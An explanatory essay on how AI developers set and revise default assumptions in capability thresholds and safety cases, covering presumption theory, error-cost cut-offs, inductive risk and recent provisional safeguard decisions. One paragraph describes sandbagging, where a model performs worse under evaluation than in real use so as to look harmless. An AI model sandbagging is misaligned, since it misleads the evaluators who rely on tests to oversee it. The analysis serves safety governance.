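# Default assumptions in AI capability thresholds and safety cases: how to set them and when to revise them

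## What a default assumption does in a threshold or a safety case

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. Several have published a safety framework, a company-wide policy for assessing and limiting such risks. Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.

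OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical capability threshold. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices, people with only a basic technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". Assistance is counterfactual if it lets them do more than they could with the tools available in 2021. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must tighten security around it and have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company.

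A definition of this kind specifies what follows once a model has reached the level, but not how to treat the model while nobody knows whether it has. Someone still has to make decisions about access, security and release in the meantime, and a default assumption is whatever that person takes as true when making them.

Safety cases also use defaults. A safety case is a document that sets out, step by step, why the available evidence shows a system to be safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, a reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write that the practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older method of checking a product against fixed design rules. They concede that there is little empirical evidence on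 whether safety cases work, and that critics think the cases give false assurance.

The simplest kind for AI is what Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call an inability argument. Cut to three lines, with an invented task, it might run:

1. To help a novice make a biological weapon, the model would have to be able to correct a failed laboratory procedure.
2. The model cannot do this, even after testers trained it on human demonstrations.
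3. So the model cannot give a novice that help, and the developer may release it.

The extra training in line 2 is a form of elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do. If the effort was good enough, the testers have ruled the capability out, meaning they have shown, to a stated confidence, that the model lacks it at the level that matters. According to Clymer and colleagues, training must also reliably bring the ability out, the model must stay incapable as people modify it after release, and the red team (the people playing attacker, who chose the task) must be roughly as good as real users at finding ways to cause harm. A reviewer will rarely be certain that all these conditions hold, and so needs a default here too.

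### The parts of a default

One example of a default is the rule "treat each new flagship model as above the biological threshold until the developer satisfies an expert panel that it is below". Its content is the assumption that the model is above the threshold. Its trigger, the event or finding that puts the default into force, is the arrival of a new flagship model. Its displacement standard, the quality and amount of evidence needed to set the default aside, is whatever satisfies the panel. The rule also specifies who must provide that evidence, in this case the developer.

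The trigger for a default is easy to leave out, and *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation, And Presumption Of Constitutionality* (2006) gives a legal example. Brazil's Civil Code presumes a child legitimate only if the birth comes at least 180 days after the wedding. When judges presume that a statute is constitutional, the only condition is that a legislature enacted it, which is true of every statute. The paper concludes that this is not a real presumption, only a way of saying that laws stand until a court strikes them down. That may define "presumption" too strictly, but whether a default has a trigger matters for AI, because one that covers every model gives nobody an occasion to ask whether it suits a particular model.

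### What a default is not

A default can contradict the best estimate of the facts. Bodlović (2019), in *What determines the strength of practical and cognitive presumptions?*, points out that an accusation is some evidence of guilt, since nobody would have accused the person without any evidence. Courts still presume innocence. In other cases the default and the estimate agree, as when a person has been missing for seven years without explanation and is probably dead. He argues that even then the law presumes death for a practical reason, typically so that the heirs can divide the estate.

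A Bayesian prior is a probability that someone holds before seeing new evidence and revises with each new piece. A default stays fully in force until the evidence meets the standard for displacing it. Suppose a team starts out 30% confident that its model is above a threshold, and tests lower that figure to 15%. If the displacement standard is 5%, the default still applies, and the team must act as it did before the tests even though its estimate has halved.

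Worst-case assumptions also differ from defaults, which evidence can overturn and which need not be pessimistic, as the presumption of innocence shows. Some safety cases rest on the claim that monitoring and restrictions will contain a model even though it is capable. Clymer and colleagues note that such cases conservatively assume that some users and models will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. Evidence that most users are harmless does not remove this assumption, because it is a condition of the analysis.

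A default puts a duty on other people, unlike a working hypothesis, which organises one person's inquiry and can be dropped at will. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, explain how valuable this is in a dispute. Someone who asserts a claim has to defend it, while someone who merely assumes it does not, but cannot stop an opponent from refusing it. A presumption has the force of an assertion without the duty to defend it. Developers and regulators therefore both have a reason to want the default set their way before any evidence arrives.

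### Missing defaults

Suppose a company tests a model for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, finds nothing alarming, and releases it. The company has implicitly assumed that the model is safe from every danger it didn't test for. This is a missing default, an unstated assumption that applies when nobody has checked, usually that an untested danger is absent. It determines the decision as much as a written rule would, but there is no standard for what evidence would displace it, and nobody is responsible for bringing evidence against it.

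Missing defaults can arise from reasonable choices. OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that evaluators can measure them. A threshold that nobody could measure would be of little use, but this requirement means that a danger OpenAI cannot yet measure has no High threshold. The company keeps a second list, with potential responses, for some capabilities that fall short of the criteria, including help with nuclear and radiological threats, but a danger on neither list is assumed to be absent.

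Safety cases partly remedy this. Buhl and colleagues state explicitly that, by default, reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. They add that writing a safety case makes a developer spell out what its framework leaves implicit, such as the assumption that a model below every threshold poses no unacceptable risk. In their sketch of a case, the developer explicitly allows for one year of improvement from better prompting and from software built around the model, and must write a new case once actual improvement exceeds that allowance.

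However, this remedy is incomplete. The three-line argument above starts from "unsafe until shown safe", but line 1 depends on the red team's idea of what a weapon-maker would need. If reviewers accept that idea because nobody has named another route, they are assuming that no other route exists until someone finds one, which is a lenient default within a case that starts from a strict one. How strict the case is in practice then depends on whether anyone looks for defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a claim or the step from evidence to claim.

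### Ullmann-Margalit on proceeding without knowing

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave the most influential modern account of such rules in "On Presumption" (1983). In her standard form, if some fact *p* holds, the person whom the rule addresses shall "proceed as if *q* were true", unless or until they have sufficient reason to believe that *q* is false. She called the "unless or until" part the rebuttal clause. In a phrase that Godden and Walton quote, rules of this form are concerned "not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them". The rule and *p* together therefore establish only that *q* is presumed, not that it is true. For example, a release committee doesn't learn anything about a model by presuming that it is dangerous.

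The rule also binds only people who have to act. On her account, presumptions are for cases where information is missing or conflicting and a decision cannot wait. A researcher with no decision to make can answer "I don't know", but a committee considering a release cannot, because postponing it is also a decision. Crummey's *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (2025) similarly describes legal presumptions as practical instructions that a court follows until somebody meets a particular burden of evidence.

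The need to decide does not settle which way to decide, so Ullmann-Margalit held that each presumption needs its own justification, which can be epistemic, moral or procedural. The presumption of death has an epistemic justification, since most people who vanish for that long have died. The presumption of innocence rests mainly on a moral one. In a review of her collected essays, *Normal Rationality*, Pettigrew explains that people would rather acquit someone guilty than convict someone innocent. He also gives what looks like a procedural justification. A presumption is a second-order decision, a decision about how to decide, and making it in advance stops individual judges and juries from breaking ties haphazardly or with prejudice.

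All these grounds have counterparts for AI models, and they need not agree. If the previous model came close to a threshold, that is an epistemic ground for presuming that the next one is above it. The harm a model could do without safeguards is a moral ground for the same presumption, while the loss to legitimate users from needless restrictions weighs against it. A company might also want a fixed rule so that it doesn't have to settle the question again just before each launch, when the pressure to release is greatest. This last ground supports having a default but gives little reason to choose one over another.

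Ullmann-Margalit, in a passage from 2000 collected as *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability*, suggested a way to choose a default. In her view, defending a presumption in favour of having more knowledge meant defending the belief that it would give better results in the long run than the opposite presumption. This test doesn't require anyone to show that a default is usually true.

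According to Pettigrew's account of her work as a whole, Ullmann-Margalit thinks people need presumptions because formal decision theory sometimes gives no guidance and is sometimes too demanding for them to follow. Someone who knew the probabilities and how good or bad each outcome would be could choose the action with the best expected result without a presumption. An untested model seems a clear case where this isn't possible, because nobody has a well-founded probability to use.

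### The two burdens

The duty to bring evidence has two components, which Bodlović (2022) separates with an example in *Presumptions in argumentation*. Anne and Jim are about to leave home, and the chance of rain is 50%. Getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing, so Anne proposes that they proceed as if it will rain. Jim disagrees. If he says he read in the tea leaves that the day will be dry, he has explained his view but given Anne no reason to share it. If he reports a forecast of 45%, he has met the burden of production, which is the duty to present enough evidence for a question to be considered.

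Jim has not yet won. Suppose he has to show that the chance of rain is below 40%. If the best he can show is 41%, he and Anne take the umbrella. Jim carries the burden of persuasion, which means he loses if the evidence leaves the question unsettled. The presumption put that burden on him, and it stays with him throughout the argument, but the burden of production can pass back and forth. If Jim produces a forecast of 25%, Anne has to find support for her side.

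When a model is presumed to be above a threshold, an engineer's feeling that it is harmless carries almost no weight. If the model fails a set of test tasks, that result would normally meet the burden of production and oblige the other side to respond. Only results that reach the displacement standard meet the burden of persuasion. People disagree about who should carry that burden for AI models and how heavy it should be.

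### One untested model under two defaults

Suppose a developer has trained a new flagship model and must decide whether to release it, but no one has tested it for biological risk yet. The developer could apply either of two rules.

| | Below until shown above | Above until shown below |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The model lacks the dangerous ability | The model has the dangerous ability |
| Trigger | Training of a new flagship ends | Training of a new flagship ends |
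| Displacement standard | Evidence that it reaches the threshold | Evidence that it falls short of the threshold |
| Who must bring the evidence | Whoever wants stronger safeguards | Whoever wants to do without them |
| Result if nobody has tested | Release with ordinary safeguards | Stronger safeguards before release |

A formula by the legal theorist Daniel Mendonca, which *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation, And Presumption Of Constitutionality* reproduces, makes the mechanism exact:

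[Pro(P) & ¬Pro(¬Q)] → O Pres(Q)

If someone has proved P and nobody has proved that Q is false, then one must presume Q. Let P be the fact that training of the new flagship has ended. Under the lenient rule, Q is "the model is below the threshold", so the developer must presume that it is below unless someone has proved that it is above. Under the strict rule, Q is "the model is above the threshold", so the developer must presume that it is above unless someone has proved that it is below. Because the test is missing, nobody has proved either, and the two rules lead the developer to opposite decisions.

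The two defaults can still disagree after some testing. Suppose "shown" means 95% confidence in both rules. Under the lenient default, a developer treats the model as below the threshold until the probability that it is above reaches 95%. Under the strict default, the developer treats it as above the threshold until that probability drops to 5%. At probabilities in between, such as 60%, 30% or 8%, the two rules give opposite answers. Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI with its Astra model in 2026, had to act while they could not rule out a dangerous capability. A developer can also move between the two positions with a two-threshold rule, which adopts a default at one probability and drops it only at a lower one. For example, the developer might start treating a model as above the capability threshold when the probability reaches 20% and stop only when it drops to 5%.

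The choice of rule affects the developer's incentive to test. Under the lenient rule, a company that tests less finds less and has fewer safeguards to build, whereas under the strict rule it has to pay for good tests if it wants to avoid the safeguards. The rules also lead to different outcomes when a test turns out to be invalid. Suppose a model appeared harmless because it was sandbagging, that is, performing worse under evaluation than it would in real use. Once reviewers discover this, they can no longer rely on the result, and under the strict rule the model again counts as above the threshold. Under the lenient rule, the model stays below the threshold unless someone can show that it is dangerous.

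## Choosing a default by the costs of being wrong

The strict and lenient defaults can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. One way to choose between them is to compare the two mistakes a developer could make: treating a dangerous model as safe, or applying safeguards to a model that doesn't need them.

Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the capability threshold, *L* the expected loss from treating a dangerous model as safe, and *C* the cost of safeguarding a safe one. A developer that treats the model as safe is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost of error is *pL*. A developer that treats it as dangerous is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Assuming danger is the cheaper policy when

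*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 5, in any unit that covers both, the cut-off is 5/105, or about 4.8%. The developer should treat a model with an 8% chance of being above the threshold as dangerous, and one with a 3% chance as safe. Other values move the cut-off a long way:

| *L* | *C* | Assume danger when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
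| 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 25 | 20% |
| 20 | 5 | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |

Only the ratio of *L* to *C* matters, which is why two of the rows match. Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, with *L* as the benefit of treating a sick patient and *C* as the harm of treating a healthy one.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how bad each error would have to be for a given default to make sense. A developer that waits for 95% confidence before treating a model as dangerous is acting as if needless safeguards were nineteen times as bad as an unguarded dangerous model. A developer that demands 95% confidence that a model is safe is acting as if the reverse were true. The second ratio is much easier to believe for a capability that could help someone cause mass harm.

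The cut-off settles both the content of the default and its displacement standard. If a rough estimate from earlier models puts *p* above 4.8%, the developer presumes danger, and evidence has to bring *p* below 4.8% to displace the presumption. (If changing safeguards is itself expensive, this may justify a two-threshold rule.)

### What belongs in L and C

*L* is smaller than the harm a dangerous model could do, because misuse may never happen and safeguards wouldn't stop all of it. Suppose a dangerous model creates a 1% chance of an attack that does 21,000 units of harm, and safeguards would prevent half of this expected harm, or 105 units. If the safeguards cost 5 units whether or not the model is dangerous, then *L*, the net loss from leaving them off a dangerous model, is 100 units.

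*L* is larger when the harm is irreversible. A company cannot recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that encode what the model learned), so *L* includes all later misuse. If the company runs the model only on its own machines, it can add safeguards after the first signs of trouble, and *L* covers mainly the harm done before then.

*C* includes the money spent on safeguards, the delay to release, and the loss to legitimate users whose requests the safeguards refuse. It also includes some harm to safety, because a security team that cannot use the model to find flaws in its own software stays exposed to attackers who use other tools. A developer that leaves this harm out of *C* will overstate the safeguards' net benefit to safety.

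Both numbers also depend on whether rivals adopt safeguards. If another company offers an equally capable model without them, attackers can use that model instead, and the first company may lose customers. Suppose the first company's safeguards would now prevent a tenth of the expected harm instead of half. The harm averted falls from 105 to 21, *L* falls to 16, and the cut-off rises to 24% even if *C* stays at 5. This reasoning is sound for one company, but each company can apply it to the others until none has safeguards. A regulator who can bind all of them should instead count the harm they would prevent together.

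Whoever chooses the default may also not bear both costs. A company bears most of *C*, while an attack would mostly harm strangers. A company that counts only a tenth of *L* will use a cut-off of 33% where 4.8% would be right. Regulators may lean the other way. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives far too much weight to errors of commission, such as approving a harmful drug, compared with errors of omission, such as holding back a useful one. They think the agency's wish to avoid blame makes this worse. An AI regulator could easily do the same, since the victims of an attack are easier to identify than the people who went without a tool.

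### Testing before choosing

The developer often has a third option, which is to test before choosing. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two cut-offs in the probability of disease for the equivalent problem in medicine. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower cut-off, treat above the upper one, and test only between them, where a test is worth its costs and risks.

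Keep *L* at 100 and *C* at 5, and suppose a test costs 0.5 units, catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A developer that tests and follows the result pays for the test, loses 100 if it misses a dangerous model, and loses 5 if it safeguards a safe one. Its expected cost is

0.5 + (0.1 × 100)*p* + (0.1 × 5)(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9.5*p*

If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, treating it as safe without a test has an expected loss of 100*p*. This is lower than the expected loss from testing when *p* is below about 1.1%. Treating the model as dangerous without a test has an expected loss of 5(1 − *p*), which is lower than that from testing when *p* is above about 28%. Between these two values, the developer should test.

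A worse test narrows this range. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, it is worth running only when *p* is between about 2% and 7%. For a model that starts at 20%, passing the better test lowers *p* to 2.7%, which is low enough to overturn the presumption of danger. Passing the worse test lowers *p* only to 12%, and the developer should still safeguard the model, so the worse test can't change the decision.

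The developer also needs an assumption for the weeks while the test runs. The loss from publishing a dangerous model's weights is as large as ever, but caution now means only a short wait. If the loss from waiting is 0.5 units, the cut-off drops to about 0.5%. The option to test therefore favours a stricter default in the meantime, provided that the test will happen and somebody will act on the result.

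### When nobody can estimate p or L

Rough estimates can be enough to apply the formula. If *C* is 5 and *L* is between 50 and 1,000, the cut-off is between 0.5% and 9.1%. A team whose estimates of *p* range from 15% to 40%, all of which exceed the cut-off, should assume danger without settling their disagreement. The choice of default remains unclear only when the plausible range for *p* overlaps the range for the cut-off.

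When reliable probabilities aren't available, some people turn to worst-case rules, which don't need them. The best known, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A developer following it would adopt safeguards whenever they improved the worst case, even if the model was almost certainly harmless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example of how this can go wrong. One option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would yield 15.

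In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected more generally that people who follow a worst-case rule act as if nature were arranged to frustrate their particular wishes. He still thought that maximum caution was sometimes wise, but that an account of when was missing.

Stephen Gardiner later offered one, drawing on John Rawls. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would use maximin only under four conditions:

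- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threat is realistic.

An untested AI model may meet the first condition, and it may meet the last two if earlier models came close to a dangerous capability. The second condition is harder to meet because many people care a great deal about what a capable model could do for medicine, and because safeguards that might fail do not guarantee an acceptable minimum.

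Another rule, minimax regret, counts forgone benefits too. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best alternative would have. Leaving safeguards off a dangerous model has a regret of *L*, and putting them on a safe one has a regret of *C*, so a developer minimising its largest regret adopts safeguards whenever *L* exceeds *C*. The developer doesn't have to state a probability, but the result is the same as applying the error-cost formula with *p* set at 50%.

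These two cautious rules can conflict. In an example by Sven Ove Hansson, a lake is dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if people add the chemical and the lake dies anyway. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because the largest possible regret is then 5, if the lake dies anyway, compared with 7 for doing nothing when the chemical would have worked. So when a precaution can itself do damage, deciding to be cautious doesn't determine which rule to use.

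### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has the same difficulty, and some versions of it are stronger than others. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, goes further by calling for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm" and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

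The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids them all. It seems to give guidance because people notice only some of the risks. For example, someone applying the principle might forbid the release of a model with strong cyber skills because attackers could use it. But withholding the model could leave hospitals with security flaws that it would have found, so the principle forbids that too.

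The philosopher Daniel Steel defends a version of the precautionary principle designed to avoid this. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he starts from the requirement that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. Each version of the principle then states how much must be known, what harm is in question, and what precaution follows. The precaution must be proportionate. For Steel, this means that the same version must not also recommend against the precaution, and that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

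The principle "avoid any step that might possibly lead to catastrophe" fails for the cyber model because it rules out both releasing the model and refusing to release it. A developer following Steel would require somewhat more evidence before applying the principle, enough that it no longer ruled out its own remedy. Suppose tests show that the model can run attacks unaided, while the claim that withholding it from the general public would lead to a catastrophe is only a guess. The principle would then support restrictions, and if screened access for security teams protected people as well as a blanket refusal did, the developer should prefer screened access because it has fewer drawbacks.

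Steel's version of the principle answers the charge of contradiction, but someone must still choose the level of safety to aim for and decide what counts as evidence. Sunstein's point has less force against the error-cost rule because *C* already includes the risks of caution. Rough estimates, where available, achieve most of what the principle is meant to achieve and make the trade-off easier to see. The principle is most useful when a developer says it will wait for better numbers before doing anything.

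### Who decides that the evidence is enough

Someone has to supply *p*, and philosophers disagree about whether scientists can do this without judging how bad a mistake would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner argued that people should require more confidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

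Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more confidence than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis for everyone, that decision may be wrong for at least one of them. Given the same probability instead, each can take into account how bad a mistake would be in their own case.

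Reporting a probability suits AI developers well because the same test result may bear on releasing a model to a few vetted researchers, selling it to the public and publishing its weights. *L* differs for each, and a probability lets developers make each decision separately, whereas a report that the model "passed" treats all three as one.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% must accept the hypothesis that it is 10%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses of that kind either, though he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view.

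In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) raised a more practical problem. Scientists make risky choices long before they have a result to report, when they choose methods, decide which data are sound, and interpret ambiguous findings. In one study of dioxin and liver cancer, female rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours. Some scientists took this as a sign of a safe dose. Others noted that a group of 50 rats could not reveal an increase of one percentage point, which would matter greatly across a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

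Testers of AI models face similar choices when they decide which failed attempts to discard as technical faults, or whether a half-correct answer counts as help. A release committee that receives only a final probability cannot see these choices or apply its own values to them. Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth having, but testers need to report how the probability would change if they had made the doubtful choices differently. Otherwise the committee may add caution to an estimate that is already cautious enough, or assume the testers were cautious when they were not.

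### Caution at every step, or one margin at the end

Resolving each doubtful choice in the safer direction seems prudent, but the effects multiply. Suppose a team estimates *L* from five factors: how many people would try to misuse a model, what share would get past its refusals, what share of those would succeed with its help, what share of attacks the authorities would fail to stop, and how much harm each attack would do. If five analysts each triple their own factor to be safe, the product is 3⁵, or 243, times too high. An *L* of 100 becomes 24,300, and with *C* at 5 the cut-off falls from 4.8% to about 0.02%. The developer would be adopting safeguards at odds of roughly 1 in 4,900, although nobody had argued for that figure. (A share cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far some factors can be inflated, and caution about quantities that are added together does not compound like this.)

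*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) found the same pattern in how US agencies estimated cancer risks. Assessors might assume that factories ran at full capacity, that someone spent their whole life at the most polluted spot, and that humans were as vulnerable as the most sensitive animal tested. Nichols and Zeckhauser calculated that doubling each of five independent factors overstates the expected risk by a factor of 32. For one dry-cleaning fluid, switching between two plausible values for each of three factors changed the estimate by a factor of 35,000.

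They also showed that inflated estimates can make people less safe. Suppose a person must be exposed to one of two chemicals. Chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Chemical B is probably harmless, but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. The expected risk from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from A. But someone who looks only at the worst case will choose A.

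Uneven caution also distorts priorities. If risk A is twice as dangerous as risk B, but assessors overstate A twofold and B tenfold, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. An AI developer could make this mistake when dividing its effort between biological and cyber risks. The area with more untested assumptions would look worse simply because assessors had added caution in more places.

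Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that scientists report a range of estimates with the probability of each, and that policy makers act on the expected value. If society especially dreads some outcome, policy makers should give that outcome more weight instead of overstating how likely it is. Nichols and Zeckhauser could largely set aside attitudes to catastrophe because most environmental carcinogens cause scattered cases. AI developers cannot set them aside, because the harms behind their thresholds could occur all at once. The advice to put extra concern into the weight instead of the probability still applies, and for a developer that weight is *L*.

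A developer may still want a margin because it distrusts its own estimates. Suppose each of the five factors has a 5% chance of being more than three times its best estimate, and that the errors are independent and lognormal, so that a factor is as likely to be more than three times its estimate as less than a third of it. To have a 5% chance of underestimating the product, the developer should multiply its best estimate of the product by about 12. Tripling every factor multiplies that estimate by 243 and reduces the chance of underestimating to about 1 in 8,500. The single margin is smaller because the five factors are unlikely to all be far above their estimates at once. If one mistake could make all five estimates too low, the right margin would be closer to 243.

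Reviewers can also question an explicit margin, asking why it is 12 and not 5, and reduce it when better evidence arrives. When five analysts each build some caution into their own work, it is hard to find and even harder to remove, because each adjustment looks reasonable alone.

Some practitioners doubt that risk estimates run high. The director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration argued, in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, that Congress may be wrong to consider risk experts overcautious. An estimate could be too low despite cautious inputs if it omits a whole route to harm. Tripling each listed factor might make up for the omission by luck, but the size of the correction depends on how many factors the team listed, not on what it missed. A developer worried about unlisted routes would do better to look for them and include an allowance for them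 in the margin.

Caution at every step is useful only for showing that safeguards aren't worth their cost. If a team inflates every factor and the expected loss from leaving safeguards off is still below their cost, it can stop there, because more realistic numbers would only lower the expected loss. If the inflated estimate is above the cost, the team needs a more realistic one before it can decide.

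## Adopting stronger safeguards when a capability cannot be ruled out

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stronger safeguards to models that they had not shown to be dangerous. They followed roughly the same procedure. Each company began to prepare after an early sign that models were approaching a capability threshold. When tests of a new model did not rule the capability out, the company adopted the safeguards provisionally, and further testing could lead to a final determination.

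| Date | Model | What the company had not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Significant help for people with basic technical training in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Meaningful help for novices in causing severe biological harm |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Automated cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of important security flaws |
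| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack on them, with little or no human guidance |

### The early signal

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Opus 4, was far enough below the weapons threshold to keep the company's baseline protections, known as ASL-2. But it had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to launch its next most advanced model under stronger protections, ASL-3, even if nobody had shown by then that the new model needed them. Anthropic wanted the protections ready in advance and expected the first version to need debugging.

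OpenAI gave a similar warning in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), about a month before it launched ChatGPT agent. It said it expected upcoming models to reach its High level. It had already put early versions of its safeguards on models such as o3, which was still below High, and had used the experience to fix problems in how staff reviewed flagged conversations.

In November 2025, OpenAI rated the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High capability threshold in cybersecurity but expected models to cross it soon. The following month, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said the company was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'". Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in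 November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* noted that OpenAI did not say when it expected the first High model.

OpenAI applied this assumption to its preparations, not its ratings. It still rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High in its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*. Preparing for every model as if it might be dangerous is less burdensome than restricting every model, and it shortens the wait for working safeguards after a worrying test result.

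### Failing to rule the capability out

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it explained that its policy requires ASL-3 protections for a model that reaches the threshold and for one that the company has not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic therefore has to show that a model is well short of the threshold to use the weaker protections.

Anthropic could not rule out the capability in Opus 4. The model did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside red teams reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. These results did not prove that Opus 4 would significantly help a novice. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, had improved more modestly, and Anthropic concluded that it did not come near the threshold. Anthropic also ruled out that Opus 4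 needed ASL-4, the next level of protection.

The evidence on ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, was more mixed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten hard biology questions that depended mainly on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. But it did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions and scored below the median expert on questions about fixing laboratory procedures. Experts who tried it thought it could help people who already had laboratory experience, but found that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

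Some of the low scores were also poor evidence that the model lacked an ability. During part of SecureBio's testing, the agent did worse than o3, but it had begun answering after one short step of reasoning instead of its usual long series of searches and calculations.

OpenAI's main argument for the High rating was that small gains add up. Its previous models were already "on the cusp", and recent improvements that each looked minor could together take a model across the threshold. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before it. If each release gains three points, the change between one model and the next might never be significant, but the total gain over ten releases would be 30 points.

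The reasoning is easiest to follow for GPT-5.3-Codex. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company says it reviewed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills:

- discovering advanced exploits (ways of using a security flaw to break into a system);
- carrying out an attack from beginning to end;
- operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection.

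OpenAI chose one test for each of the three skills. It treats a model that fails any test as below High, but passing all three isn't enough to establish a High rating, because the tests are easier than attacking a well-defended target. Earlier models had each failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule High out, although the results didn't prove that the model had reached it.

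The change from the previous model was small on some of these tests. On the consistency test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. If both models had three attempts at each of the 34 tasks, that is a difference of about three attempts out of 102. The gap was larger in simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8.

Some outside evidence pointed against the High rating. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on challenges that require planning and running a multi-stage attack under realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI kept the rating anyway, which was reasonable under a strict default because repeated failures can result from weak elicitation or too few attempts rather than a lack of ability.

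### Safety buffers

The words "sufficiently far below" describe a safety buffer, a margin between what a model does in tests and the level of ability that would be dangerous. The buffer allows for abilities the testers missed, better prompts and tools that users may develop later, and further training between rounds of tests. Because of the first two, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation effort as a lower bound on what a model can do.

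Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous when it scores about 70% on some test, and that better prompts and tools might add 15 points. A model that scores 60% is below the threshold but might reach 75% with those improvements, so the developer should keep treating it as dangerous. Only a score below 55% would be low enough to drop that assumption.

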